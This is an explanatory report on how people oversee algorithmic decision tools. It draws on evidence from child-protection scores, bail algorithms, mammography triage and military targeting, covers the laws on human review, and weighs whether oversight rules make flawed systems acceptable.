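Grimon and Mills ran a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers discusses the case and decides whether to send an investigator. The teams investigate about 30% of reports. For randomly selected families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years.

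The score came from a regression model that relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. It did not use the new allegation or recommend what to do. Managers encouraged the teams to look at the score but didn't require it, and the notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of cases where it was available. About 170 workers and 4,681 children took part.

The researchers judged the decisions by the children's later hospital visits, using records from the whole state. They combined six types of visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as those for injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for those who didn't. Hospital admissions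 with an injury fell by 21%, although this result is less certain (*p* = 0.068).

Grimon and Mills had registered the six types of visit before the trial, but not the method of combining them. Most other methods gave similar results. The weakest result, from a simple count of visits, was a 13% fall with a *p*-value of 0.10. The trial found no clear effect on how many children were reported again or entered foster care, but it was too small to detect moderate changes in foster care.

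The teams achieved this without following the score. They chose different families to investigate, but they investigated the same share as before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. With the score available, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, although that difference was only borderline significant.

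The score probably helped by saving the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new report. When the score was available, their notes mentioned siblings or custody about four percentage points more often and used more words that compared the present with the past. Almost all of the benefit was in difficult cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. However, the researchers can't rule out that any reminder to consider the family's history would have worked as well as the score.

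The trial is good evidence of augmentation, since teams with the score did better than teams without it. The evidence for synergy is weaker. The law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done. They took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by risk and assumed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30%. They also assumed that skipping a family that the team had investigated would do no harm, which favours the algorithm. Teams with the score still did slightly better than this estimate under realistic assumptions about the value of an investigation, but the difference could be due to chance. The paper's claim that people with the algorithm would outperform automation is plausible but not proven.

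### When the software showed the wrong score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a similar tool in August 2016, and a fault then gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff respond to errors. Some of the model's input data arrived as zeros, so the software sometimes displayed a score that was too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 reports. They later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what call workers saw and did.

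The county's tool went further than Colorado's. If the predicted risk of foster care was high enough, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who didn't want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. Even so, workers didn't investigate 34% of the cases with this label, or 43% of those where the label was wrong because the software had overstated the risk.

Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that workers were finding families who needed help, not just matching the corrected score by chance. When scores were too high, workers clearly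 departed from them only in the highest range.

The workers could have produced this pattern without noticing the fault, because they could hear the call and look up the family's records, which often held the information the model had missed. If they gave these sources enough weight, their decisions would follow the true risk even if they believed the displayed score was correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records was a major reason for the result. They also point out that the staff had learned the job before the tool arrived, and that new staff who start with the tool might not have the same ability.

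The study is limited evidence that people will catch errors. Most wrong scores were close to the right ones. The corrected scores were also only predictions, so overriding a wrong score was not always right. Workers still investigated more than half of the families whom the software had wrongly labelled.

The tool changed which reports workers investigated. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They still investigated about 45% of all reports, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could. The Allegheny staff's decisions therefore became more consistent with the score, unlike those of the Colorado teams, but neither group followed it blindly.

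### Hiring managers and doctors

Studies of other professions also find that many overrides are mistakes. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found in 2018 that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees. They also cite Abaluck and colleagues, who studied guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors did no better than if they had chosen at random.

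Other medical evidence is more favourable to professional judgement. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. That experiment used past cases, so the radiologists' decisions did not affect the patients.

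### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

Good and bad overrides differ most clearly in the information behind them. In the mid-Atlantic city, skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked alike in the data. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The skilled judges did better than their model, so their additional information was improving their decisions. Whatever else the unskilled judges considered was adding noise, since they did worse than their model.

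The unskilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings from court staff that a defendant might be dangerous. They also overreacted to other cases. After another of their defendants committed a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the unskilled ones put far more on demographic factors such as race.

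Professionals' private information is most useful when they know the software lacks it. The Colorado teams knew that the score left out the new allegation, so they knew what to add. The water company's engineers would know this too if the screen showed that the forecast did not include contractors' reports. But having more information than the software does not guarantee better decisions. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had plenty of information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them used it badly.

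Professionals can be right to override a recommendation even when the prediction behind it is correct, because a high risk doesn't mean that the proposed action will help. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups: people who will behave well with or without cash bail, people whom bail would stop from offending, people who will offend either way, and people whom bail would make worse. Bail reduces crime only in the second group, but an ordinary risk score can't distinguish that group from the third. In Colorado, investigators had already visited 30% of the highest-scoring children during the previous year, so visiting them again might have added little.

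Experience is not always a reliable guide to skill. The skilled and unskilled judges had similar years of experience, but the skilled ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In Allegheny County, the experience that seems to have mattered was practice at reading the original records without a score.

Workload has mixed effects on how people use recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automated advice. In Colorado, where teams had only minutes for each family, the score helped most with complex cases, probably because it shortened the search through old records. Software that speeds up routine searching can give people more time to question its advice, but adding another screen to check may leave them less. Some departures from recommendations reflect limited capacity rather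 than judgement, since an agency that can investigate only 45% of reports can't act on every high score.

Blame and incentives affect decisions even when the information stays the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases where judges received an explicit recommendation with cases where they did not. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's interpretation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who releases someone on the software's advice can cite it if the person commits a crime.

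Public scrutiny can push in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges appear to have been avoiding criticism, because a release that ends in a violent crime may reach the newspapers, while nobody can identify a detained person who would have behaved well. Managers who blame staff only for visible failures should expect them to override recommendations to avoid such failures, even when doing so causes serious harm elsewhere.

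Overrides can also do harm when professionals treat similar people differently. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score. But overrides also prevented some harm in Virginia, where judges declined to give young people the longer sentences that following the tool would have meant.

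In Colorado, the score may have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but with it they investigated both groups at similar rates. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

### Older scores and newer models

All these tools are simple by current standards. The bail tools add up points, and Colorado's is a regression. The decisions were made between 2015 and 2022. Better prediction methods might not have changed the results much. Angelova and colleagues found that the mid-Atlantic city's scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

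How people respond to a score may be only a limited guide to how they respond to a language model. None of these professionals blindly followed the software. *Man and machine* likewise finds no sign of over-reliance in the research on judges, and cites evidence from Virginia that the influence of recommendations declined over time. But a score is only a number, so professionals have to look elsewhere for reasons to accept or reject it, whereas a language model can summarise the file and write a persuasive case for its recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested in 2020 that staff who saw a digest of the data might have trusted it and stopped checking the records. Their study could not test this because Allegheny's tool displayed only the score.

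### Why an override rate proves neither control nor error

The five settings have very different override rates, and the rates don't reveal where people made good decisions.

| Setting | Departures from the software | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | 18% of recommendations | Misconduct 2.4 points higher than with the algorithm alone |
| Bail, Dane County | 24.5% with the PSA shown, 30.1% with it hidden | No measurable change in accuracy when the judge saw the PSA |
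| Bail, Utah | About 52% with the PSA shown, 58% with it hidden | Rearrest figures alone can't show the effect |
| Child protection, Allegheny County | 34% of "mandatory" labels, 43% of wrong ones | More investigations led to services after the tool arrived |
| Child protection, Colorado | None to count, because the tool made no recommendation | Less harm to children than without the score |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies define a departure differently. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants counted as released if they paid cash bail and as detained if they couldn't. The same bail decision could therefore count as following or overriding a recommendation to release, depending on whether the defendant had the money. In Wisconsin and Utah, setting cash bail against the recommendation counted as a departure whether or not the defendant paid.

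Even within one workplace, a high override rate doesn't prove that people are making mistakes. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them will override it often without making any prediction errors. The best and worst judges in the mid-Atlantic city had similar override rates, so a manager who discouraged overrides to improve decisions would have restrained both groups equally.

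A low override rate doesn't prove that people are deferring to the software, because they might have made the same decisions without the recommendation. To check this, the clinical studies of reliance patterns recorded a first diagnosis, and the trials in Wisconsin and Utah hid the recommendation in some cases.

Suppose the water company's planner accepts 95% of the platform's recommendations and overrides 5%. The override rate doesn't measure how much the platform influences her. If she would have made the same choice without the recommendation in 94% of cases, the platform has almost no influence on her, but if she would have done so in only 60%, it determines about a third of her decisions.

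## Deciding which decisions a person must make or approve

Since people improve some recommendations and spoil others, an organisation can't make its decisions safer simply by adding an approval step to all of them. It has to choose, for each kind of decision, what a person does and what the software does alone. Five arrangements are common:

- **The person decides with advice.** The software offers a forecast or some options, and nothing happens until the person chooses.
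- **The person approves each action.** The software prepares one action and carries it out only after approval.
- **The person handles exceptions.** The software acts on routine cases and passes the others to a person, which is called deferral.
- **The person audits samples.** The software acts on every case, and the person checks some of them afterwards.
- **The person sets policy in advance.** The software applies rules and limits that a person has fixed, without a review of individual cases.

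### Levels of automation

The standard vocabulary for these choices comes from research on aircraft and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Onyx's imaginary platform, for instance, automates nearly all the gathering, analysis and execution, but a person makes the final choice of action.

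For the selection stage, they used a ten-level scale that Sheridan had developed with William Verplank in the 1970s.

| Level | What the software does | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Person decides alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Person decides with advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Person decides with advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Person decides with advice |
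| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Person approves each action |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | Approval by silence |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Person can audit every case |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Person audits samples |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | No reliable audit |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Policy set in advance, or no control at all |

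The scale describes how a single case is handled, so two of the five arrangements don't fit it neatly. When a person handles exceptions, most cases are at level 7 or above and the rest are at level 4 or below. When a person sets policy in advance, the software may decide every case without her and still follow her rules exactly. A supplier that describes its whole platform as "level 5" therefore doesn't explain how the platform handles different cases.

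Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If the water company's planner falls behind, inspections are late at level 5, but at level 6 they go ahead without anyone having reviewed them. The company should choose the level whose failure does less harm.

Parasuraman and his co-authors judged automation mainly by its effects on people: their workload, their awareness of the situation, their complacency and the decline of their skills. They treated the software's reliability and the consequences of errors as secondary. An accurate system could therefore still be a poor choice if staff lost the ability to take over when it failed. Sánchez (2026) reports a possible example in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. After endoscopists began using AI routinely, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4%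 to 22.4%. This was a single before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the fall.

### Grounds for choosing

The worse a mistake would be, the more it is worth paying someone to check for it, provided they can spot it. A needless inspection costs the water company £400, while wrongly cutting off a hospital's supply could kill people.

Decisions that are easy to reverse may need less review, even when there are many of them. The consulting firm Deloitte cites Amazon's distinction between decisions that a company can easily undo (two-way doors) and those it can't (one-way doors). The water company can cancel a work order until the crew leaves, but it can't recover a pump that it has scrapped. A company can undo a mistake only if someone notices it in time, so software that makes reversible decisions on its own still needs audits or a way for people to complain.

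Some decisions leave no time for approval. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure that control rooms can calculate, the Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline for an action to take effect minus the time the action needs. If a pump will overheat in six hours and a crew needs four hours to reach it and switch to a spare, the planner has two hours to decide. If recommendations wait three hours for approval, this one will be approved an hour too late. The company could shorten the wait for approval, station a crew nearby or let the software send the crew without approval.

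Railway operators are exploring different ways to divide decisions between people and software, according to Mussi and colleagues. In the most automated approach, software reschedules trains on its own, and supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as the delay thresholds. In another, dispatchers work with the software to propose and check alternatives.

The reviewer's accuracy relative to the model's also matters, because a reviewer's overrides can do more harm than good, even when the decision is serious. The remaining grounds are volume, which limits how long anyone can spend on a case, and legal duty, which can override all the others. The table shows how the water company might weigh these grounds.

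| Decision | Arrangement | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a sensor that has stopped reporting | Software acts, staff audit a sample | Cheap and easy to undo |
| Send a crew on a routine inspection | Software acts, planner handles exceptions | High volume, and a wasted visit costs £400 |
| Stop a pump during a pressure surge | Engineers set the limit in advance | Only seconds to act |
| Scrap an ageing pump | Head of maintenance approves each case | Expensive and irreversible |
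| Cut a hospital's supply for repairs | Named manager decides with advice | Lives at stake, and the hospital has information that the software lacks |

### Forty-three seconds a case

Volume is the easiest criterion for organisations to check, because it takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose a health insurer's platform makes 4,000 recommendations a day, and eight reviewers each have six hours to check them. Together they have 8 × 6 × 3,600 = 172,800 seconds, or about 43 seconds per recommendation.

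If a proper review takes six minutes, each of the eight reviewers can do ten an hour. Working six hours a day, the team can review 480 of the 4,000 recommendations, or 12%. Reviewing all of them properly would take 400 hours a day, so the insurer would need 67 reviewers.

Real reviews can be much shorter. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process applied to claims for care that patients had already received.

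Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes a less extreme version, in which reviewers study the most complex cases and approve the rest as a batch. The system then records a name and a time for every case. CureIS Healthcare, which produced the article, has a commercial interest in the problem, and the article gives no data on how common the practice is.

The invented insurer has to decide how to use its 48 hours. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 recommendations are wrong. A six-minute review catches 80% of the errors it covers, and a 43-second look catches 10%. Suppose also that the insurer can rank the recommendations by how likely they are to be wrong, and that the top 480 contain half of the errors. For simplicity, assume that reviewers never change a correct recommendation to a wrong one.

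| How the reviewers spend the day | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 seconds on every case | 4,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Six minutes on 480 random cases | 480 | 24 | 19 |
| Six minutes on the 480 riskiest cases | 480 | 100 | 80 |

Looking briefly at every case catches no more errors here than properly reviewing a random eighth of them, and targeting the reviews catches four times as many. But targeting still leaves 100 errors among cases that nobody sees, so the insurer should keep some reviews for a random sample of those cases. At 80 a day, it would check 1,600 in 20 working days. If 3% were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 4%, and the insurer could judge whether that was acceptable.

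The decision record should mark the other 3,520 recommendations as automatic decisions under a named manager's policy. If it marks them as approved by a reviewer, nobody can later tell which decisions a person examined.

### Choosing which cases to pass to a person

A simple way to choose is to set a confidence threshold. The software acts when its predicted probability is close to 0% or 100%, and defers to a person when it is in between. Particle.news' *Confidence-Guided AI Cuts Mammogram Reading Burden 38% With No Loss in Detection* summarises a study at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands that applied this approach to 41,469 past breast-screening examinations. The AI closes the case when it is confident that an examination is normal, recalls the woman for more tests when it is confident of cancer, and leaves uncertain examinations to two radiologists. In the study, 61.9%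 of examinations were uncertain. The study was retrospective, so the AI's decisions did not affect any woman's care.

The Radboud system measured uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. This works badly if the decision threshold is far from 50%. The water company inspects any pump with a failure probability above 6.25%. At that probability, entropy is only about a third of its maximum, so the software might treat the case as fairly certain, even though the choice between inspecting and not inspecting is as close as it can be. A pump with a 50% risk has maximum entropy, but the company should clearly inspect it.

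A review, like a better forecast, is valuable only if it could change the choice. Suppose the crew's notes on the 6.25% pump would show that the risk is really either 0% or 12.5%, with equal chances. Inspecting this pump without reading the notes gains nothing on average. If the company reads them first, it inspects only when the risk is 12.5%, for an expected gain of £400. That happens half the time, so the notes are worth £200 on average. If the notes on the 50% pump would show a risk of either 30% or 70%, reading them is worth nothing, because the company would inspect the pump either way.

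A confidence threshold also doesn't account for the person's ability. A case that is hard for the software may be even harder for the engineer. Learning to defer addresses this by training a model to predict who will do better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that the most accurate rule is to defer to the person whenever they are more likely than the model to be right about that case. If reviews are expensive, the person's advantage must also be large enough to justify the expense.

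Suppose the software and an engineer check three kinds of pump for damaged bearings, and the engineer decides without seeing the software's answer.

| Kind of pump | Number | Software right | Engineer right | Threshold: defer if software is below 80% | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 800 | 90% | 80% | Software | Software |
| Submerged | 100 | 70% | 60% | Engineer | Software |
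| Cast-iron | 100 | 85% | 95% | Software | Engineer |

The software alone gets 875 pumps right. The confidence threshold lowers this to 865, because it sends the engineer the submerged pumps, which she gets wrong more often than the software does. Learned deferral raises it to 885 by sending her the cast-iron pumps instead. Both methods use the same amount of her time.

To train a model to defer cases to people, developers need past cases that include both a person's independent decision and the right answer. Training rewards the model for its own right answers on the cases it keeps and for the person's right answers on the cases it defers. Few organisations have these records for every kind of case, and outcomes may be missing where nobody acted. The model also learns the abilities of the people in the records, so it may defer a decision about a cast-iron pump to a new engineer who has never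 repaired one. A confidence threshold is easier to explain and needs less data, so it is a reasonable starting point if the company checks that people do better than the model on the deferred cases.

Either method needs checking whenever the model or its data changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. A rule that sends every "10" to a second radiologist would therefore select different women after an upgrade. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a live trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites revealed a shift in the data that required recalibrating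 the threshold.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a division of labour between AI and radiologists on 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read each examination. Half the women in the trial, chosen at random, had this double reading. For the other half, an AI system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it.

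In the procedure that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, one radiologist read the examinations scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored from 8 to 10. It flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone.

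A radiologist read every examination, and the AI determined only how much human attention each woman received. In the 342 cases where the software failed to process an examination, the woman got the standard double reading.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
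| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first three rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and the rise in false alarms was too small to distinguish from chance. The workload figure is a count of readings, so it doesn't show exactly how much time the radiologists saved.

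Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more cancers isn't enough to show a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These are often cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the final results. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI arrangement met their criterion, but the trial did not show that using AI reduces interval cancers.

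MASAI gives good evidence that an organisation can cut review by almost half without losing accuracy if it directs the remaining review to the right cases. But the extra cancers could have been detected because of the second reading of high-risk cases, the marks on the images or the instruction to recall the top 1%. The trial introduced these together, so their effects can't be separated. It also had no group in which the AI cleared women by itself. Sánchez notes that none of the three published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of harmless cancers.

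The result may not transfer easily. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, notes that the randomised evidence of higher detection came from one country and one AI system. It reports that accuracy varied widely between studies and advises each programme to validate the software on its own patients.

The safety precautions are easier to copy. The researchers decided in advance that the arrangement would fail the safety test if it detected 3 or fewer cancers per 1,000 women. They checked after enrolling 80,000 women and found a rate of 6.1, so the trial continued.

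### Approval at speed: the Maven Smart System

In MASAI, the software reduced the number of readings so that radiologists could concentrate on risky cases. The US military uses similar tools to make more decisions with its Maven Smart System, whose main software contractor is Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the system combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models put a box around possible targets. A user selects one, compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and orders the strike from the same screen. On the ten-level scale, this is mostly level 3 or 4, with a person making the final choice.

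CSIS reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That was ten times what was possible before. After three weeks, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

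No public source gives the number of people who reviewed targets in Iran or the time they spent on each. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) describes an aim of classifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour. If a team of 20 shared that work equally, each object would get 72 seconds. This figure isn't an estimate of review time in the war, because the aim and the team size come from separate reports and classifying an object is only one step towards a strike.

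*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Feldstein says operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. He also argues that leaders have confused the speed and number of strikes with military success.

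On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Media reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. By late November 2026 the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so it remains unclear what the software displayed, who approved the target and whether more time would have prevented the strike. An outdated record could mislead even a careful reviewer who saw nothing else.

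CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people validate the AI's labels. CSIS offers evidence on speed and staffing but none on accuracy. Tech Brew reports that in US military tests up to 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. Newer versions may be more accurate. If a similar gap remains, human review could correct many errors, but only if analysts have enough time to check the labels.

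Training also affects the quality of review. The U.S. Army is developing a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators, and one of the officials responsible says training must come as quickly as possible because the system is spreading so fast.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. In his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing practice can make that kind of error faster. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm increased after the technology arrived, but the timing alone can't show that AI caused the increase.

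Maven also involved a dispute over who sets policy in advance. CSIS reports that Anthropic, which supplied the system's language model, refused to remove contract terms barring the model's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use" and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is challenging that label in court.

### What the law requires

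Some laws on human oversight require that a person be able to control the software, some give people a right to a human review, and some allow only a professional to make certain decisions.

| Law | Decisions it covers | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Decisions involving high-risk AI | Effective oversight by competent people | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
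| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about people made solely by software | Allowed only on certain grounds, with safeguards | 25 May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same kind of decision, under UK law | Safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data | 5 February 2026 |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions on medical necessity | A licensed clinician decides | 1 January 2025 |
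| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers' denials on medical necessity | A medical director reviews each denial | 1 July 2026 |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI to design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

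Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt from this rule. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to a European equivalent of Maven.

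High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety components in the water supply. If the water company operated in the EU, software that monitors pressure to protect the public could qualify, while a tool that only schedules routine inspections might not. The oversight duties for these listed uses were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

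Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

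Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even when a person clicks a button to approve each decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. In that situation, having a bank employee approve the final decision would make little difference.

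In the UK, the 2025 Act replaced Article 22 and loosened the rules on automated decisions. Organisations can now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so the insurer's 43-second approvals could count even though a person clicks on every case.

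The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. To be exempt from regulation as a medical device, software for health professionals must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The guidance doesn't require anyone to approve anything. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the review condition, since a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Software that analyses medical images, as MASAI's did, isn't exempt at all. The 2026 revision relaxed the policy on software that gives a single recommendation. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

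State insurance laws come closest to requiring a person to make a real decision. In Arizona, before an insurer denies a claim or prior authorisation request on grounds of medical necessity, a medical director must review it individually and exercise independent medical judgement. The director can't rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether a human assistant or AI. California requires a licensed physician or another competent clinician to make decisions on medical necessity, and forbids AI to deny, delay or change care on that ground.

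Neither state specifies how long a review must take, but the duty still affects staffing. Suppose 600 of the invented insurer's 4,000 daily recommendations are denials on medical grounds. At six minutes each, reviewing them would take 60 hours a day, more than all eight reviewers have together, even if all were qualified. The insurer could hire more doctors or recommend fewer denials, but it couldn't lawfully use a confidence threshold to skip the review.

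### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that many of these rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found three common approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may override the software, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

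He argues that people generally can't do what the policies require. They follow wrong advice, override right advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality, and neither training nor explanations have reliably solved this. He also argues that the policies still make governments more willing to use flawed algorithms, because a person appears to be in control. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line worker instead of the agency that bought the software or the company that made it.

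In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a proprietary risk score when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. The court accepted the score partly because judges kept their discretion, although nobody had shown that judges could tell when the score was wrong.

Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the agency, not remove people and let the software decide. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal and could reject it.

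Green's first claim is arguably too general. Child-protection teams in Colorado made better decisions with a score than without it, and MASAI's radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings. But researchers tested both arrangements before recommending them, as Green would require. The mid-Atlantic bail judges are closer to the situation he describes, since most of them did worse than the algorithm they could overrule.

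A stronger objection is that human oversight has purposes besides accuracy. A person who loses a benefit may be entitled to explain her circumstances to an official with the power to change the decision, even if the official makes as many mistakes as the software. Green's evidence on error rates doesn't answer this objection or settle at what stage a person should be involved. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, separates oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects it afterwards. An appeal can give someone a hearing without an official approving all 4,000 cases beforehand, although it won't help people who don't know they can appeal or who are harmed immediately.

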